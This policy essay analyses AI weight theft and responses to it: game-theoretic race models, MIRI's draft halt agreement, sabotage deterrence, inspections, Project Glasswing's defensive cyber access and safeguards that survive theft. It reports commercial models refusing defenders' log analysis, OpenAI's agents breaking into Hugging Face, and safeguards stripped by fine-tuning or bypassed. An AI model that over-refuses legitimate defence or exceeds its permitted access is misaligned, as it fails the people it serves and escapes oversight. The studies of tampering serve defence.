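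A rival that expects a superintelligence project to defeat its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it finishes. If the project succeeds, its owner will have a system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power, and losing control of that system would put the owner in mortal danger. Gaining such an advantage would also require very rapid progress, which leaves little time to work out how to keep control. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would give a few people power over the rest of their country.

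If rivals can steal the project's weights and research, they may keep pace, and the United States will have funded their progress. If they can't, they may attack instead. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security would probably concentrate the work in one place, where a single strike could destroy it. The risk of theft supports their case, but they would oppose the race even if the weights were perfectly safe.

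However, a rival that can keep pace by stealing weights has much less reason to start a war. Someone who fears war more than losing the lead might therefore conclude that laboratories with weak security are safer.

Katzke and Futerman then use game theory to ask whether the two countries could avoid the race. The table gives one country's payoffs, in numbers they chose for illustration.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
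|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Holding back is much better than racing if the rival also holds back, but racing is slightly better if the rival races. This is called a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. A country should hold back if 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Each government has so much to gain from mutual restraint that it needs only a little confidence in the other. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

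This conclusion depends heavily on valuing a lone win at only 2. A government that was confident of controlling superintelligence might value winning alone at 12, above the 10 it gets from mutual restraint. It would then race whatever its rival did, and inspections would not change that decision. Advocates of mutual restraint therefore have to persuade governments that winning is dangerous for the winner, which many supporters of a national project deny.

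### A draft agreement to halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, has drafted the most detailed terms for an agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely. They think this might take decades.

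The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed freely |

Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows.

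To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and track new ones, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have tracked uranium. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the larger sites. If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the country's AI work.

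The draft also restricts research, a step that Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. Better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. If this continued, after a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today, and the upper limit would have very little effect. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

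The draft is mainly meant to prevent a misaligned superintelligence. That danger would remain even if nobody could steal a model, so the argument doesn't depend on theft either. Scher and colleagues do rely on leads being short. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The draft nevertheless suits someone who expects theft, because it is meant to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues write that once a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. That would require much more intrusive inspections, and a stolen copy could escape them. The draft also lists the loss of America's technological lead among its drawbacks, but this matters less to a government that expects to lose the lead anyway.

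Scher and colleagues want a halt before AI can automate AI research, and there may not be much time left for that. Rendall and colleagues think such automation may already be at an early stage, because AI coding agents now do a large part of AI engineering. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign the full agreement, and propose starting with transparency measures and building up to it.

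### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Critics of such agreements often say that each country would do better by cheating. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model when this is true in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state may win safely, lose safely, or suffer a catastrophe along with everyone else. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none.

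Which choice is better depends on four quantities. The first is the gap between the two states' ability to build superintelligence. The second is the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0, if losing does no harm, to 1, if the winner takes everything. The third is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, which is measured against a safe win worth 1 and can be much larger than 1. The fourth is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

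Roussel and colleagues find that a moratorium is in both states' interest once *C* is high enough relative to the other quantities. A simplified version of their model, with invented odds of winning, illustrates this condition. Suppose two states are evenly matched and one pauses. If the other pauses too, it keeps a 50% chance of reaching superintelligence first. If it races, that chance rises to 80%, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control.

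value of pausing = 0.5 + 0.5(1 − *W*)

value of racing = 0.8(0.85 − 0.15*C*) + 0.2(1 − *W*)

Pausing is better whenever *C* is greater than 2.5*W* − 1. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the state should pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. If *W* is 0.7, this threshold falls to 0.75. If *W* is below 0.4, the state should pause even if the only harm it counts from a catastrophe is losing its win.

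The model does not include theft, but theft would affect two of its quantities. A loser that can copy the winner's system loses less, so *W* falls and a pause becomes more attractive. Theft also narrows the gap between the two sides, and Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are level. Their model therefore gives no general answer on whether theft makes a moratorium more likely.

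In the full model, the outcome also depends on what each state expects the other to do. When fear of catastrophe is very high, both pause without needing to trust each other, and when it is low, both race. When fear is moderate, both may prefer a joint pause but worry that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the trailing state continues because it sees a chance to overtake.

Governments act on how dangerous they believe superintelligence to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the belief that it is dangerous is spreading, and they cite expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But a moratorium requires both the American and Chinese governments to fear superintelligence, and American polls are weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes.

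### How a limit would end

Governments may be more willing to accept a limit if they know how they can get out of it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

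Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training compute, and recommends that the cap run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. A simple expiry date would be easier to verify, but developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race.

A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke intends this for cases where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond before the new one was finished.

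Finke's assumptions cover chips, construction times and an American lead of about seven months, but not theft. A country that already had chips and stole a member's model would not need to build a data centre, so four months' notice might be far too long. The victim would also find it hard to invoke the withdrawal clause if it had to disclose a theft that it could not prove.

### What inspectors could and could not check

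An earlier proposal, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), starts from a premise closer to theft. They suggest that the United States might not need international cooperation, at least in the short term, if export controls on chips and very strong security around its weights preserved its lead. If the weights cannot be secured, one of those two protections is missing, so theft is one of the conditions that would make an agreement necessary, though the mechanisms they describe would be useful for other reasons as well.

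Chips are the easiest thing to check. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips might report their own location, which servers around the world could confirm by timing the chips' replies, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake these replies. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than look for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and many small sites can work together on one training run.

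Checking what known chips are doing is harder. The operator could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample on computers that both governments trust, but Scher and Thiergart call such computers "a tall order". They think a cruder method looks more promising. Engineers could connect 128 chips closely to one another but give the group only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a larger training run.

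A stolen model can be hard to detect because its file fits on a few storage drives and uses no power until someone loads it. If a country ran the model on monitored chips, inspectors might see only that the chips were running an existing model, which MIRI's draft allows. The draft also lets anyone keep 16 chips unmonitored, which could be enough to serve a small number of users. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold almost 1.3 terabytes, which may be enough for a compressed version of a frontier model.

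Scher and Thiergart's most promising method for monitoring the use of a model is to keep its weights inside a data centre and watch that data centre closely. This method depends on the weights being secure, which the theft assumption rules out, and it does nothing about copies taken earlier. An agreement could still limit how widely a country runs a stolen model, because running it for millions of users takes a great many chips. It could also stop anyone from building a better model with large training runs.

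### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In early 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy that could begin without a treaty. They expect any great power to threaten sabotage if a rival tries to build a superintelligence that could dominate it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

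The attacks might begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on buildings. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the energy supply of data centres among the possible targets. The development most worth deterring is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They believe this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

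Nuclear deterrence rests on the promise to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM a country strikes before its rival's project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, since the developer loses its progress either way. They see the standoff as a way to gain some years in which governments could set up inspections and move to a more stable arrangement.

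The strategy depends on rivals being able to see into each other's projects. A government that can't tell whether its rival has begun a recursion may attack a harmless project or wait until it is too late. Spies can probably see a good deal at present. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, which helps their strategy by making projects visible and vulnerable. They advise countries not to harden their projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation. The sealed sites that supporters of a government-run project want could easily look like one.

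They also argue that the chance to steal models may help keep the peace. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Deterrence does not apply to terrorists and criminals, who may own nothing worth threatening. Sabotaging a laboratory would not affect a copy of the weights they already had. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore combine deterrence with nonproliferation, arguing that every state has an interest in keeping dangerous AI from such groups.

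*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, notes that security would then have to be strong enough to stop non-state actors but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, close to where the December 2026 assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic, so this kind of deterrence would require little improvement in security. But a state that can look into a project may also be able to copy its weights, and criminals could then try to steal them from that state too.

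### The objections and the replies

Much of the criticism concerns red lines, the acts that would trigger an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that AI takes over research gradually, so a country could approach a recursion in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. A model trained to write better software also tends to become better at AI research, even if its developer didn't intend it. If the recursion took only days or weeks, rivals might have no time to act.

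Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, yet no country has taken down the American power grid.

The reply deals better with vagueness than with the problem of detection. A government knows when its power grid has gone down, but it may not know when a foreign company has automated its research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that the threat of sabotage would help states demand inspections from their rivals. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. States could get this information through espionage at first, but only if it worked well enough, and the strategy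 would weaken if laboratories became much harder to penetrate.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips may be spread across many sites and owners, and staff could cut the power before an attack got to most of them. If saboteurs corrupt a training run, the developer can restore an earlier saved copy. MIRI reports that in exercises simulating an AI race, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but did not halt it.

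Hendrycks and Khoja doubt the work could easily be hidden or protected. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They also count delay as a success. A country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on defence, and its refusal to negotiate would warn its rivals. Their argument is reasonable, but it describes a way to slow a determined rival, while the original proposal was meant to deter one. Saved copies are a particular problem because a country that kept its weights in several places could lose a data centre and resume elsewhere.

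MIRI fears that if threats against a rival's AI project are not enough, states would have to threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI, which carries a much higher risk of war. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection. Rehman and colleagues also warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too soon.

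Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that agreed steps of escalation and regular talks would reduce them. They are right that governments would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project even if no one had proposed MAIM. But under the proposal, governments would also treat such attacks as legitimate and leave their own projects exposed to them, which could make an attack easier to start in a crisis.

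MIRI would move the red line to something outsiders can see sooner, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A country would then face a threat for building the means to train a dangerous model, before it had trained one. Inspectors would monitor much the same things under MIRI's draft agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja also want deterrence to develop into inspections and enforceable agreements, so they disagree with MIRI less about the goal than about whether threats of sabotage can keep working long enough to reach it.

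### Whether easy theft makes an agreement more likely

The risk of theft could encourage restraint by making a lead less valuable. The government in the earlier example values winning alone at 12 and mutual restraint at 10, so without theft it would race whatever its rival did. Now suppose that a rival that held back has a chance *t* of stealing the finished model, and that a successful theft leaves each side with a payoff of 1, the same as if both had raced. Racing alone is then worth 12 − 11*t*, which is less than the 10 from mutual restraint once *t* is above about 18%.

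| Chance that the rival steals the winner's model | Value of racing while the rival holds back | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 10.9 | No amount is enough |
| 30% | 8.7 | 35% |
| 50% | 6.5 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 2.1 | About 1% |

The last column assumes that each side is equally good at stealing from the other. Suppose instead that one country has a 90% chance of stealing its rival's model, while the rival has only a 10% chance of doing the same. The better spy can expect to keep what it builds. Racing alone is worth 10.9 to it, so it will race. The other country would prefer mutual restraint but has to race too, because it can't count on copying the winner. Theft therefore helps an agreement when both sides are exposed to it and know it. A government that wrongly believes its own laboratories are secure will race,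 just as the better spy does.

A halt also makes theft more valuable. While development continues, a stolen model soon goes out of date. If the United States were seven months ahead when an agreement stopped all large training runs, it would stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted, unless China stole the American models. One theft would close the gap for years, perhaps decades. China would have a strong reason to steal the models just before signing, and the United States would have an equally strong reason not to sign until it had secured them.

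Inspections add to the difficulty. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare largely because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose a country's secrets. An inspector who can examine a data centre's chips may learn how to get at the weights stored there. Katzke and Futerman think governments could keep this risk small by housing large training projects apart from military AI systems. That would protect the military systems, but inspectors would still visit the building where the training projects' weights are stored.

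## The view that society should prepare as if the capability had already spread

A country can protect its own power companies and hospitals without anyone else's consent, whereas agreements and deterrence depend on what a rival government decides. Supporters of this strategy say that as soon as a developer's internal test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, society should act as if a capable rival will soon have it too. Nobody has to establish whether a theft took place, which is useful because the victim may never find out.

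### What changes on the day of the test

Outsiders usually learn what a model can do when its developer announces it. By then the weights may have existed for months, and a spy service inside the developer's network could already be using them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about America's unreleased models than American security officials do. It recommends that the government keep in touch with developers about all their internal models, including those they never intend to release. Under the planning rule, a developer would report a dangerous test result immediately rather than at launch.

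Defenders would get early access too, before the developer had finished the safeguards needed for a public release. They would also change which software repairs they make first. Security teams often start with flaws they know attackers are exploiting. If a rival may have a model that finds hundreds of new flaws, security teams also need to search the software where an undiscovered flaw would do the most damage, or where updates take longest to reach users.

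Under this view, threat assessments would count unreleased models. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. An analyst who counted only Chinese models would plan for an attacker who stalls about halfway, but one who took this view would plan for an attacker who nearly finishes, because China might have stolen an American model.

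### Helen Toner's adaptation period

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, made the general case for preparation in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first model with a given ability is expensive, and few organisations can build one. Better methods and chips then make the same ability cheaper, until many people can have it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $1.2 million after four years, even if chips got no cheaper. Preventing this spread permanently would require increasingly tight control over ordinary computing and research. Toner would rather use the time before an ability becomes cheap, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare society for it.

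Toner's argument concerns falling costs and would hold even if nobody stole anything. A state that steals the model doesn't have to wait for costs to fall, but everyone who can't steal it still does. Planners therefore need defences against the best spy services by the day a test shows that a model has the capability, and defences against criminals by the time the capability becomes cheap or someone publishes a model that has it.

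The second deadline can come quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found in 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders, but only defenders who can use the best closed models get the full benefit.

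### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders that kind of access in 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws and write working attacks on them with little human help. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered the model to selected organisations for defensive work. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name.

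*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that the launch partners were already using the model in March. Anthropic's terms excluded companies in China and Russia, and independent researchers who look for flaws in other firms' software had no access either. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people an attack could affect is a reasonable basis for deciding whose software to repair first.

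The partners quickly found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Anthropic model.

Mosk compared the large companies in the programme with Chinese and Russian technology firms. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure did not change. Because the total grew, the share exploited fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. This suggests that publishing many more flaws did not help attackers. Mosk could not see whether customers installed the fixes.

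Outside researchers' response helped companies without access. A researcher who had previously worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down its reporting.

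By November the backlog was far larger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of Anthropic's public records by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic counted 37,966 possible flaws, and Garrity found 217 marked as fixed, or about 0.6%. Most of the others had not been through Anthropic's checks and reached a maintainer. A fairer measure is the share fixed among the roughly 5,080 that had, which is about 4%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

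Many of the reports were also poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had examined 34 of the 45 he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Anthropic said in October that it did not have enough people to check what its models found. A company can assign engineers to fix its own code, but a volunteer may have only a few free evenings to work through 45 reports.

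### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the public release of Fable 5, Anthropic's own filtered model of this class. Anthropic said at the launch that questions on some sensitive topics go to a weaker model.

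In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The weights were public by late September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Barry gives a similar, independent estimate of the delay in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, which places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

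Defenders in the first group therefore had about five months from the announcement, or six if they started in March. The software industry usually allows 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it, so five months allows fewer than two rounds of finding, fixing and publishing. The organisations that joined in June had less than three months, and some of their work was interrupted by the June export order, which led Anthropic to switch off its newer Mythos model. These figures assume that nobody stole the model, because defenders would have had no head start against a state that had copied the weights in March.

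The spread of the ability has not yet caused the catastrophe that some people predicted. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in the autumn that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in risk. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October", then made him nervous about this claim, though he largely stands by it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. When Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build an attack on Firefox, for example, the attack still required getting people to visit a malicious website. But two months is a short time in which to judge, and defenders had spent the months before GLM-5.3 repairing software that a leak in April would have left exposed.

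### Zuckerberg's argument for openness

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that keeping models closed would mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model small enough to fit on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal, and that most technology companies do little to prevent it. If all the leading models were closed, he expected a few big companies and hostile states to have them while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without.

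Meta also had commercial reasons for openness, since it benefits when other companies build on its models. It released more open-weight models in April 2025, but that July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it made open. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company's next major model might be closed. Zuckerberg's argument about spies applies at least as strongly to a more capable model, so Meta's caution suggests the company gives other considerations more weight.

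An incident in July 2026 supports part of his case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's security team wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites the incident as a case of a provider's safeguards blocking a defender. The incident does not show that every defender needs open weights, since a provider could arrange emergency access for people it had vetted.

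Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions push people towards unsupervised alternatives when there is no supervised one. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their employer had banned. This is evidence that people evade restrictions, but an employee using a banned chatbot is very different from a criminal with a stolen model.

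### From one state to everyone

Zuckerberg argues that because hostile states will have a model, developers may as well publish it. This overlooks the people who would get the model only if it were published. Criminals may get nothing from a theft if the thief keeps the model secret, but publication would give them its capabilities immediately.

There is now good evidence that AI hacking abilities spread from a few organisations to the public within months, but through other developers' open releases, not theft. Even when a model is published, not everyone can run it. Commey notes that Kimi K3's developer recommends using at least 64 AI chips, which few small groups have.

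Planners can still assume the capability has spread when they repair software. Even if only one state has the model, repairs meant to stop criminals remove real flaws. The assumption is much more dangerous as a reason to publish weights, because publishing them spreads the capability. Planners who rely on it can also assign limited staff to protect the wrong organizations. A state that wants to spy or prepare for war will probably target government networks, telephone companies and power grids, whereas criminals will attack any hospital or small firm that might pay a ransom.

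### A model of who is delayed

Commey's paper puts these considerations into a mathematical model. A laboratory has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can choose among four policies:

- keep the model behind a controlled service;
- give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later;
- publish the weights at once with safeguards;
- publish them at once with almost no safeguards.

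If the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute, whether through theft, distillation, their own research or a rival's release. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait for something easy to use.

Let *λ* be the rate at which a group finds a substitute, so that the average wait is 1/*λ* years. The chance that the group is still without one after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). If the model is worth *q* to the group, publishing it at the start adds, on average,

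added capability at time *t* = *q* × e^(−*λt*)

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year of withholding, 61% of these adversaries would have a substitute, but only 50% of defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, publication adds 0.39*q* for the adversaries and 0.50*q* for the defenders. Commey's central result is that withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Easy theft makes that more likely. But opportunistic attackers have a rate near zero, so publication gives them almost all of *q*.

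Commey compares the policies by adding up the benefits of access, then subtracting the harm from attacks and a separate one-time penalty for irreversible losses. With his starting values, the best policy is to give defenders the model first and publish it with safeguards 1.72 years later. Publishing immediately with safeguards is a close second. Commey warns against treating the 1.72-year delay as a recommendation, partly because his analysis capped the delay at two years.

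He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, defenders first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These are shares of the combinations he chose, not probabilities. When he widened the range of assumptions, controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations, nearly as often as publishing with safeguards. The table shows how often controlled access was best when one assumption was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

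| Assumption | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic attackers | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

Faster theft weakens the case for keeping weights closed, as Zuckerberg argued, but the other two assumptions matter more. If the irreversible loss is large enough, controlled access can be better than publication no matter how quickly adversaries find a substitute. Nobody has measured any of these quantities well, so the model is more useful for identifying disagreements than for settling them.

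It also gives a formula for the chance that a typical defender finishes deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy at rate *μ* and have the model to themselves for *τ* years, then

chance of a real head start = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Commey's starting value for *μ* is 2.5, which means defenders take almost five months on average to make repairs. With a Glasswing-like head start of five months, their chance of finishing in time is about 55%. If theft is easier than he assumed and gives attackers another route to the capability that takes six months on average, the chance falls to 41%. If defenders also take a year on average, it falls to about 20%. Open-source maintainers, who had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, look more like the one-year case. Giving them money and staff to make repairs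 might help more than several extra months of exclusive access to the model.

### Resilience as the neglected defence

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion from a broader argument. In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They want institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their case does not depend on theft, but it still applies if weights are stolen, because working backups make a hospital safer whoever holds the model.

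Glasswing is good evidence for their view that organisations set the pace. The model found thousands of flaws within weeks, and people then had to check them, repair them and distribute the fixes. But slow organisations are a problem for resilience too. Attackers also need time to adapt, though a criminal group can adopt a new tool without the approvals and testing a hospital needs before changing its systems.

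### Attacks that nobody can absorb

The main objection is that some attacks would do catastrophic damage however early the warning. A software company can release a fix in days, but the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months to go from a published genome to authorisation, even though governments spent heavily to speed them up. If a stolen model helped someone make a more dangerous virus, five months' notice would not be enough to develop a vaccine and vaccinate the world, and defenders might not know which virus to prepare for. Better software also would not protect a country from a rival whose stolen model gave it a decisive military advantage.

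Supporters can reply that much of the useful preparation doesn't require knowing the exact threat. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and governments can stockpile protective equipment, improve the air in public buildings and monitor sewage for new diseases. These measures take years, so there is reason to begin before any test shows that a model has the capability. They would also help against a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted even if no theft occurred.

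The reply is convincing about reducing the damage, but it does not show that society could make every such attack survivable. Under the planning rule, developers have to assume that a rival will soon have whatever they build. If defenders cannot prepare in time, that assumption is a strong reason not to train the model yet.

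## Safeguards that still work on a stolen copy

A developer that trains a dangerous model anyway can try to build it so that a stolen copy does less harm. Most of today's protections don't help, because they work only while every request passes through the developer's servers. A safeguard that survives theft has to be part of the weights, or depend on something else the thief needs to run them.

### Which protections survive

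Developers who publish their weights face the same problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, separates measures that keep working after release from those that require the developer to control access to the model. Identity checks, limits on requests and answers, and oversight of where the model runs all require that control, so a thief escapes all of them.

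| Safeguard | What it depends on | On a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring and account bans | Requests that reach the developer's servers | Gone |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate programs that the developer runs | Gone |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Present at first, but retraining removes them |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | The weights | Remains missing until the thief supplies it |
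| Resistance to retraining | The weights | Slows the thief by an uncertain amount |
| A lock tied to a chip or key | Hardware or a secret the thief lacks | Works if the thief has only the locked file |

Some developers also embed hidden marks in their models so they can trace copies. A mark might help prove a theft if the stolen model turned up in public, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model.

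A stolen copy still has the model's trained refusals, since they are in the weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well these refusals survive tampering. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (individual weights), and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 for no help to 1 for full and convincing help. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

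Larger models were no safer. Under the same attack, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, and its 8-billion-parameter counterpart reached 0.83. Even retraining on harmless material weakened the refusals. Refusals may still deter a casual user, but they won't stop an intelligence service.

### Knowledge the model never learned

Refusal training teaches a model to decline questions it could answer. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the answers by removing documents on a dangerous subject before training. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences.

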